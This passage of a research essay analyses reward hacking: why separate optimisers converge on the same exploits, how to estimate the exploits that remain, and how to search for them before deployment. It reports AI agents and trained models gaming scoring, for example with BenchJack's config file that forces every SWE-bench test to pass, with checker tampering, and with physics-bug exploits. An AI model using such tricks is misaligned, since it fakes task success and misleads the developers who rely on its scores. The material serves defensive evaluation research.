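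The other optimisers might share the habit, perhaps because their developers reused the same code. If the chance of that is 50 percent and the habit is the true explanation, a second optimiser has a 45 percent chance of finding the exploit, so its success is much less informative.

| Further optimisers that all find the exploit | Probability that the task is responsible, if they are unrelated | The same, if there is a 50 percent chance that they share the habit |
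|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 64% |
| 2 | 98% | 66% |
| 5 | 99.997% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, extra optimisers soon stop adding evidence. However many of them agree, the task can never become more than twice as likely an explanation as a shared habit, because a shared habit would also explain why they all agree.

### A model from software engineering

Software engineers ran into the same problem with N-version programming, a method for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run together, and the system uses the majority output. Supporters of the method hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

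Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was too optimistic. They imagined a large population of programmers and considered, for each input, the proportion whose programs would fail on it. The probability that two randomly chosen programmers' programs both fail on that input is the square of this proportion. Because some inputs are harder than others, failures tend to coincide even if the programmers never communicate.

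We can put exploits in place of inputs and optimisers in place of programmers. Eckhardt and Lee did not write about reward hacking, so this substitution is our own step. Let $t$ be the chance that an optimiser finds a given exploit. The chance that two optimisers both find an exploit picked at random is the average of $t^2$ over all the exploits. Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so

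$$E[t^2] = (E[t])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t).$$

Suppose half the exploits have a $t$ of 0.9 and half have a $t$ of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. If the two optimisers' results were independent, both would find an exploit with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of $t$. Once one optimiser has found an exploit, a second has an 82 percent chance of finding it, because it is probably one of the easy ones, with a $t$ of 0.9. Once both have found it, the probability that it is easy is 99 percent.

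The error from assuming independence is much larger for rare events. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs and two programs fail together on 0.37 percent, about 110 times the rate expected if failures were independent. In another invented example, from Eckhardt and Lee, a program fails on one in 5,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model this takes 17 versions.

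In this model, failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. By the same reasoning, we should expect optimisers to agree more often than chance even if they have never shared information.

This extra agreement may not come from the task alone, because $t$ also depends on the population of optimisers. Littlewood and colleagues point out that an input's difficulty depends on the process that teams use to write the programs. An exploit might similarly have a $t$ of 0.9 only because every optimiser in the population belongs to a family that favours it.

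### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of an older, heavily tested program.

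The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two of the 1,255 tests, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie in a straight line using the angle they form, but forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees.

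Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem may be harder than others, in which case the shared faults come from the problem and not the programmers. They also suggest that the faults may reflect typical human misconceptions, or that compilers and testing catch the faults unique to one program but miss the shared ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every programmer was human, wrote in Pascal and had studied mathematics and computer science. Agreement between optimisers from one family is ambiguous in the same way, because it could come from the objective or from a search bias they share.

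Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note that majority votes among three versions were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, now that language models can write them cheaply.

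### Agreement between unlike methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. In terms of exploits, let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that methods A and B find a given one. The chance that both find it is then, on average,

$$E[ab] = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

The covariance is positive if exploits that are easy for A tend to be easy for B, and negative if they tend to be hard for B. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of finding each of half the exploits and a 0.1 chance of finding each of the rest, while B's chances are reversed. Two runs of A both find a randomly chosen exploit 41 percent of the time, and so do two runs of B. But a run of A and a run of B both find it only 9 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected under independence.

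*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) is the closest precedent for applying this to exploits. It applies both models to the search for faults in a finished program. Its data cover an experiment in which 27 students who checked the code and 36 who ran functional tests looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway-signalling programs. The proportion of each group that missed each fault implies how often two people would both find a randomly chosen fault.

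| | Program 1 | Predicted by independence | Program 2 | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two code checkers | 41% | 35% | 37% | 31% |
| Two testers | 34% | 28% | 34% | 26% |
| One of each | 31% | 31% | 25% | 28% |

People who used the same method agreed more often than would be expected if their results were independent. A checker and a tester agreed about as often as expected on the first program and less often than expected on the second. In the second program, 94 percent of the testers missed one fault that only 15 percent of the checkers missed. Another fault was missed by 81 percent of the checkers and 28 percent of the testers. Each program had only eight faults, so the difference between the two programs could be due to chance.

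Similar behaviour from two different optimisation methods is better evidence about the task than similar behaviour from two runs of one method, provided the methods differ in which solutions they reach easily.

### Other explanations for agreement

When two optimisers exploit the same bug in a physics engine, their agreement is good evidence that the bug is easy to reach. It is weaker evidence about the task its designers intended, because the exploit may disappear in another engine. Agreement is more misleading when the optimisers share training code, such as a reward-clipping routine, because an observer who looks only at the game may blame the game for an exploit that the code made worthwhile. Rewriting one optimiser from scratch without that code would test for this.

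Most of the matches in earlier sections, such as the one between PPGA and MAP-Elites, are also between algorithms that explore in related ways. The right-hand column of the first table is the better guide for these pairs.

Famous exploits can make optimisers look more alike than they are. Language models may have been trained on descriptions of them, and researchers who watch recordings of play are more likely to recognise an exploit that others have described. If two agents each find the same famous exploit and several different obscure ones, observers may notice only the match.

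Published collections add reporting bias. Dharna and colleagues present 26 stories involving the work of over 100 researchers, and 16 of the stories are newly documented. They don't try to list every case, and they write that such accounts mostly circulate as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes. Lehman says the abundance of illuminating and funny anecdotes was a main inspiration for the earlier collection on evolution. Neither collection was designed to count the runs in which nothing surprising happened.

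A made-up example shows how large this bias could be. Researchers run two unrelated optimisers on 200 tasks, and both find the same exploit on 20 of them, or 10 percent. If the researchers report half of these matches but only 2 percent of the other 180 results, readers will see about ten matches and four other results, and would think the optimisers agree more than 70 percent of the time.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat reports of models exploiting tests as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of how often models do this. They also argue that similar symptoms don't establish a common cause, and they prefer comparing studies under similar conditions to counting how many support a claim.

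Tuning a task to one algorithm can also hide agreement. If designers have fixed every exploit their own algorithm found, a second algorithm can find only exploits the first missed. The two then appear to disagree, even if the second would have found all the fixed exploits too.

### Is the objective or the optimiser to blame?

An exploit appears in a run only if the task has a flaw and the optimiser can reach it. Suppose two optimisers have the following chances of ending a run with the exploit.

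| | Flaw present | Flaw repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser that explores widely | 80% | 0% |
| Optimiser that explores little | 10% | 0% |

For the wide explorer, repairing the flaw in the objective lowers the chance of the exploit by 80 percentage points, and switching to the other optimiser lowers it by 70. These reductions add up to far more than 80 points, so they can't be separate shares of the cause. The exploit depended on both the objective and the optimiser, so it can't be attributed to just one of them.

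The two remedies differ in how widely they work. When Go-Explore began to favour advanced levels of Montezuma's Revenge, the treasure room curse disappeared from its best results, but the bug was still there for other searches to find. Repairing the bug would have stopped every optimiser from using it. Agreement between unlike optimisers shows that several kinds of search can reach the flaw, so switching to yet another optimiser is less likely to get rid of the exploit, but the optimisers may still have played a part.

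Lehman describes how a search can settle on a local optimum that people didn't want, even when the objective is correct. If the resulting policy scores badly, it isn't an exploit in the sense used here, but it could look like one. Two optimisers may settle on the same poor policy because both had the same difficulty learning the task, even if the objective has no flaw.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

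Researchers could measure how much the chance of finding an exploit depends on the optimiser, the environment and the pairing of the two. They would start with a small flawed game and make several versions of it. The exploit could be close to the start in one version and far away in another, and a third could give a higher reward for the intended solution. They would repair the flaw in a fourth version to check that their method for detecting exploits raises no false alarms.

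Every optimiser would then play every version many times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance events in a run. All the optimisers would need to start without prior knowledge, maximise the same objective and have the same budget. A rule fixed in advance would determine whether each run had ended with the exploit. Including two separately written implementations of one algorithm would show how much the code itself matters.

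The simplest case has two optimisers, A and B, and two versions of the game. The table shows three patterns the experiment could produce.

| What the chance depends on | A, version 1 | A, version 2 | B, version 1 | B, version 2 | Chance that A and B both find the exploit in the same version, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| The optimiser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
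| The pairing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

If we score a run as 1 when it ends with the exploit and 0 otherwise, the total variance is 0.25 in all three patterns. Luck between seeds accounts for 0.09, and the other 0.16 comes entirely from the version in the first pattern, the optimiser in the second and the pairing in the third. The second and third patterns have the same agreement in the last column, so researchers who tested A and B on many seeds but looked only at how often the two agreed couldn't tell these patterns apart.

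The number of seeds matters because the measured chances also differ by luck. With three runs of each pairing, as in the Q\*bert experiment, luck would add about 0.03 to the apparent variance between pairings, nearly a fifth of the true variance of 0.16. With 30 runs, it would add about 0.003.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on exploits. Booth and colleagues came close by testing several algorithms on the same 107 rewards, but they measured how long agents stayed fed, not whether they had found an exploit. The railway study has the right design, with two methods, two programs and planted faults, but its optimisers were people rather than algorithms.

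The railway data also show why the detection rule should identify a specific exploit and not just a type. The faults were of two types, depending on whether the code dealt with the labels that describe a train's route over a section of track. Checkers missed 70 percent of the label faults and 33 percent of the others, while testers missed 29 percent of the label faults and 55 percent of the others. Even so, about 59 percent of the variance in the checkers' miss rates, and 83 percent in the testers', was between faults of the same type. Some of that variance is due to chance, but researchers who recorded only the type would have lost most of the variation.

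An experiment with four optimisers, four versions and 30 seeds needs 480 runs. These would take little compute in a small grid world, but about 1.9 million processor-hours at the scale of the Q\*bert experiment, where each run used 400 processors for ten hours.

The results would also depend on which optimisers and game versions the researchers compared. Four nearly identical versions of a game would make the environment look unimportant, and four variants of PPO would do the same for the optimiser. Researchers should publish the chance of finding the exploit for every pairing of optimiser and game version, as well as how the variance divides between them, so that others can add a new optimiser or version and see whether the pattern holds.

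## Can several optimisers be used to predict exploits before deployment?

Running several searches on a task before release is a good way to find exploits, and developers already do versions of it. But it is much less useful for showing that none are left, because the searches often miss the same exploits.

### Attacking a task before anyone trains on it

The kind of search that needs the least compute involves no training. A language model reads the code that runs and scores a task, and looks for a way to cheat. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that guides a coding agent through this search. The agent maps how the benchmark works, checks it against eight kinds of flaw from past incidents, and writes a program to score as highly as possible without doing the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks,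 and on nine of them its exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) had already reported an audit in which an exploit agent scored 100 percent on six of eight benchmarks.

The exploit for SWE-bench Verified was a nine-line configuration file. The benchmark restores the original test files before scoring but leaves other new files in place. The testing software loads the configuration file automatically, and the file changes every result to a pass. Qwen-14B learned a similar trick through reinforcement learning in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so reading the code can reveal an exploit that training also finds. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew about the trick.

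BenchJack shows that an exploit exists, but not how likely an optimiser is to find it. The final program may use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal run. But the agent that writes it has first studied the scoring code, which a model in training may never see.

Results also depend on which model searches for exploits. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) gave language models 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and asked for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each passing patch and the official fix on the same extra inputs, and counted the patch as an exploit only if the results differed. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same instructions, averaged 57.8 percent over three runs.

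The comparison with the official fix matters because an attacker can solve the task by accident. Rajan normally showed the attacker part of the official fix as something to avoid. When he left that part out, 31 percent of Sonnet 5.5's passing "exploits" were the official fix.

Rajan also tested whether the exploits an attacker finds predict other models' results. Across 134 public sets of results, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap has an innocent explanation, since if an attacker can pass a task at all, honest models probably can too. When Rajan compared the exploited tasks only with random sets of passable tasks, the difference from a single run could have been due to chance (p = 0.09), but it was clearer for tasks exploited in at least two of three runs (p = 0.014). This is modest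 evidence that attacks predict where scores are inflated, but it doesn't show that the other models used the same exploits.

AlphaEvolve, the program-search system, has a similar check before each experiment, in which a critique agent compares the setup with a list of patterns that led to reward hacking during the system's development. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve. The agent caught common problems before the search began, but reward hacks still often emerged during the search. One user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians responded by starting with short runs and closing the loopholes they found before running the search for days. The study doesn't report how many hacks the agent caught or missed.

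### Training a hacker and an auditor

A list of known coding flaws is little help with a learned reward model, whose mistakes are spread through its parameters. A search has to try answers and see how they score. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the hacker does this. Training uses PPO to maximise

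$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, $H$ is the hacker and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. A second network, the auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that the answer is genuinely good. The term $\log A$ is zero when the auditor is sure the answer is good and very negative when it is sure of the opposite. The hacker therefore does best with answers that score highly and don't look like exploits.

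The auditor learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious answers that the hacker produces. An answer is suspicious if it outscores the preferred answer and differs from the rejected one in an unusual direction inside the reward model. The hacker and the auditor keep training against each other.

The researchers then freeze the auditor and train a new language model on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$. In one test, the reward model gave genuine answers and exploits almost the same average score, while the auditor gave them averages of 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma$ at 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4 percent. (The scores need to be positive, because shrinking a negative score would help the exploit.)

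The results for Llama-3.1-8B were typical of the three models tested.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Length of summaries, in tokens | Programs that game the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO after retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
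| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

This defence relies on convergence, because the auditor has practised on the hacker's exploits and helps only if the new model would find similar ones. That is likely here because the hacker and the new model start from the same kind of model and use PPO on the same reward model. The results don't show whether the auditor would catch exploits found by best-of-n sampling or an evolutionary search.

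Beigi and colleagues also found that an auditor trained on one kind of exploit does not always detect another. Auditors trained on sycophancy were good at spotting padded answers, and vice versa. But when either the training or the test involved code, the auditors scored between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers warn that the method may also miss failures that come from the preference data itself. Mistakes shared by several reward models probably come from that data, so the errors most likely to affect many optimisers may be among the hardest for this auditor to catch.

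### Models that can cheat but don't

A search may find nothing because the model isn't inclined to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether a program works. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In one of the harder ones, the submitted program can alter the inputs that the checker uses to compute the expected answers.

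With reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to use these exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheating came from genuine attempts that contained bugs, which the flawed checkers also passed.

The researchers then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded in about 35 percent of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent. Auditing Qwen without asking it to cheat would therefore have missed most of the exploits it could use.

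Asking a model to cheat takes almost no effort, but it can't reveal an exploit the model is unable to carry out. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B had some success with one held-out kind of exploit, replacing a function with a fake, only after training on the other exploits. The djinn problems also contain hints, disguised as log entries or error messages, that make each exploit possible to work out. Accidental flaws don't come with hints, so a model's success rate on djinn may overstate its ability to find them.

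### Warning signs during training

If attacks before training miss an exploit, developers could still catch it early. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a flawed test. The test had the same three weaknesses that Hu and colleagues studied: an early exit, a configuration file and an object that equals any answer.

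At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each solved the problem, whether the flawed test would accept it, and how. Two other language models graded the replies. The warning score was the share of programs for which the model did well on all three questions.

The score passed 0.35 at about step 124 of training, and sustained cheating began at about step 164. The threshold was chosen to describe these runs, so the 40-step warning might not carry over to other tasks. But the score also predicted cheating better than recent behaviour did. Checkpoints that cheated less than 5 percent of the time but had a high score reached an average of 37 percent 20 steps later. Those that already cheated 15 to 30 percent of the time but had a low score reached 25 percent.

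The method cannot predict unknown exploits by itself. Its fixed set consists of programs that use known weaknesses, so developers need examples of cheating before they can measure the score. The method can warn that a model is about to use an exploit, but a search such as BenchJack would have to find that exploit first.

### Estimating how many exploits are left

When two searches find some of the same exploits, the overlap gives an estimate of the total. Ecologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals they can't see all at once. Suppose one search finds 20 exploits, another finds 15, and they share 12. The second search found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the exploits, the total is 15/0.6, which is the same as

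$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25.$$

Together the searches found 23 different exploits, so about two are left.

This works only if the exploits found by the first search are no easier for the second search to find than the others. Suppose there are 100 exploits, and each search has a 90 percent chance of finding each exploit in one half and a 10 percent chance of finding each exploit in the other. The same kind of uneven difficulty makes software failures coincide. On average, each search finds 50 exploits and 41 of them are shared, so the estimated total is 61. Together the searches have found 59, which again suggests that two are left. In fact 41 are left, and nearly all of them are in the half that is hard to find.

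The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the exploits that are easy for one search are hard for the other, so the two searches find few of the same exploits.

| Chances of finding each of 100 exploits | Shared | Found in total | Estimated total | Really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent for both searches | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| 90 percent for both, or 10 percent for both | 41 | 59 | 61 | 41 |
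| 90 percent for one and 10 percent for the other | 9 | 91 | 278 | 9 |

Every search in the table finds 50 exploits. When agreement between searches is high, the estimate is lowest and the most exploits remain unfound, which is the opposite of what a developer would probably assume.

Rajan's three runs with Sonnet 5.5 show a mild version of this. They exploited 28, 29 and 28 tasks, covering 35 different tasks, of which 29 came up in at least two runs. So 21 tasks came up in all three runs, eight in two and six in one. Two runs shared 23.7 tasks on average, which gives an estimated total of about 34, slightly fewer than the 35 the three runs had already found.

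A related method estimates the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new. It comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code and is known as the Good-Turing estimator. If $n$ finds include $f_1$ things that have come up exactly once, the estimated chance that the next find is new is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Rajan's runs made 85 finds, counting repeats, and six tasks came up only once. So about 7 percent of the finds in a fourth run, or about two tasks, should be new.

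Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied the estimator to fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It treated each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as a chance to discover one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when testing has found no errors, the estimator still gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would itself be a new species. If 10,000 trial runs of an agent include 30 kinds of behaviour that appeared only once, the next run has an estimated 0.3 percent chance of showing a new kind, and at most that chance of showing a new exploit.

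The bound is approximate. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is below $1/n$. For 10,000 runs, this guarantees only that the typical error is below one percentage point, a limit larger than the estimate of 0.3 percent. The estimator is usually more accurate in practice, but a developer who needs a firm limit on rare exploits would need many more runs.

A bigger problem is that training changes how often each behaviour occurs. Suppose a model produces an exploit once in a million answers. A sample of 10,000 answers has a 1 percent chance of including it, and the Good-Turing estimate may be correct for the model as sampled. But if the exploit scores two points more than every other answer, ideal reinforcement learning with $\beta$ at 0.1 multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the trained model then uses it in 99.8 percent of answers. Good-Turing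 estimates therefore suit a search that keeps sampling in the same way, but are of little use for predicting what an optimiser that looks for high scores will do.

### How often separate people find the same flaw

Security researchers have measured how often separate searches find the same software vulnerability. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in their data had been discovered more than once, with rates of 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 percent for Android. Earlier estimates ranged from 1 to 9 percent.

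These rates are much lower than the overlap between Rajan's runs, where a second run exploited about 84 percent of the tasks that the first had exploited. The comparison is rough because his attacker had only 49 tasks to consider, and two runs could exploit the same task in different ways. Still, repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for many people with different skills and tools.

A low rate of rediscovery can mean that there are so many flaws that people rarely find the same one, or that the flaws are hard to find, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, 2017), a set of slides presented jointly with the research organisation RAND. In the first case, fixing one flaw leaves an attacker plenty of others. In the second, nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon. Similarly, if two optimisers find few of the same exploits, there could be many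 exploits or the exploits could be hard to find.

Timing also affects the rate. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. This may be partly because nobody reports a flaw again after it is repaired, in which case the measured rates are lower than they would be if every flaw stayed open. However, Flashpoint quotes RAND's finding that an average of 6.9 years passed between a vulnerability's private discovery and its public disclosure. A few months without a reported exploit are therefore weak evidence that a system has none.

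### Repairing one exploit can expose the next

An optimiser usually returns only the best exploit it has found, so weaker ones go unreported. Suppose the intended solution to a task scores 60 points and three exploits score 80, 90 and 100. Five strong optimisers may all return the 100-point exploit. Capture-recapture would estimate that only one exploit exists, because every search found the same one. Once developers fix it, the same optimisers will move to the 90-point exploit.

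Dharna and colleagues recount that the hide-and-seek agents went through several such rounds. The first playground had no edges. The hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran away from the seekers forever, holding it behind them to block the view. They always won, so they had no reason to build a shelter. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

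The agents then developed the kind of play the researchers wanted, blocking doorways and using ramps to get over walls. They also found the physics bugs that let seekers ride on boxes and hiders push ramps through the outer wall. The ramp exploit couldn't have appeared in the first version, because the outer wall was only added in the repair.

The StarCraft agents are a less certain example. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents began handing their battles to the game's built-in AI after the designers stopped them from farming shields. But Jakob Foerster, whose account they quote, says the handover happened in the first experiments, which didn't use the reward that made shield farming worthwhile. If he is right, the two exploits arose under different objectives, and fixing one exploit didn't expose the other.

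In the study of warning signs, researchers tested the same process under controlled conditions. After about 180 steps, the model was cheating about 40 percent of the time, and the researchers copied it and repaired two of the three weaknesses in each copy's test. Within 60 steps, the copies were exploiting the remaining weakness in 49 to 61 percent of their programs. When the researchers switched another copy to a sound test, cheating fell to 3 percent, but the warning score hardly changed. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed test, and cheating passed 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 for the original model. A model that stopped cheating because its test was repaired may therefore find the next loophole sooner than a new model would.

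Developers can automate the cycle of attack and repair. BenchJack's version reduced the share of tasks it could exploit from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent on four benchmarks, and to zero on two of them within three rounds. A different attacker might still succeed where BenchJack found nothing more, since changing the attacker in Rajan's audit more than doubled the number of exploited tasks.

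The repairs need testing too. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits in his audit, and 61.9 percent of those tests also rejected the official fix. A second model reported that seven tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A bad repair can make the objective worse by penalising the intended solution while leaving the exploit open.

### Choosing searches that differ

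A search that finds fewer exploits by itself can be the better second search. In the earlier example of 100 exploits, search A has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the 50 that are easy for it and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the 50 that are hard. Search C has a 10 percent chance of finding each exploit in the easy half and a 50 percent chance in the hard half.

| Searches | Exploits found |
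|---|---|
| A once | 50 |
| C once | 30 |
| A twice | 59 |
| A and C | 73 |

C finds fewer exploits than A, but it adds 23 new ones, while a second run of A adds nine. Developers should therefore judge a search by how many exploits it finds that the other searches missed.

Models from different companies don't necessarily differ in this way. In the text games where Roth and colleagues planted loopholes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini exploited bugs in 40 percent of its sequences of games and Google's Gemma-4-31B in 36 percent. Neither used any of the other three kinds of loophole, so running both would have added little. Adding Zhipu's GLM-5.1 to either would have been more useful, because it read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of its sequences and used all four kinds at least occasionally.

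Changing the type of search can help more than changing the model. Rajan had an agent try to cheat the scoring programs of 61 scientific tasks, and it never succeeded. He then slightly altered the correct outputs to see whether the programs would still accept them, which revealed looseness in the scoring that the agent's attacks had missed.

| Search | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
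|---|---|---|
| Reading the code for known flaws | Leaked answers and unprotected scoring files | Exploits that emerge only through long play |
| Altering correct outputs | Scoring rules that accept wrong answers | Leaks and tampering |
| Drawing many answers from a model | Exploits the model already produces fairly often | Rare exploits and those that take practice |
| Asking a model to cheat | Exploits it can use but normally doesn't | Exploits beyond its ability |
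| A short training run | Exploits that small improvements lead up to | Exploits that need long training or a more capable agent |

All five take little compute compared with full training, but all five may miss an exploit that appears only above some level of capability, like stopping the car on the highway ramp. Part of the search should therefore use an agent at least as capable as the one developers plan to release, trained for as long. Developers can also bring out shortcuts with less compute by making the task harder to solve properly, since models in several studies cheated more when the proper solution took more work.

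Developers can measure what each search adds by planting exploits of several kinds and recording which searches find which. If the searches together find 18 of 20 planted exploits, their coverage is about 90 percent for exploits of that difficulty, but it may be much lower for accidental flaws that nobody thought to plant. Developers should also record every exploit a search comes across, not only the one it ends with, or have it exclude exploits already found, as the testers of the ice-hockey game did.

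Holding one search back until the repairs are finished also helps. The developers shouldn't have used this search to find or repair anything, and it should explore differently from the others. If it finds several new exploits, the earlier searches shared a blind spot, and the developers should add this type of search to the cycle and hold back a different one. If it finds none in 30 separate runs, any exploit it would find in at least 10 percent of runs is probably gone, since the chance of missing such an exploit in all 30 is about 4 percent at most.
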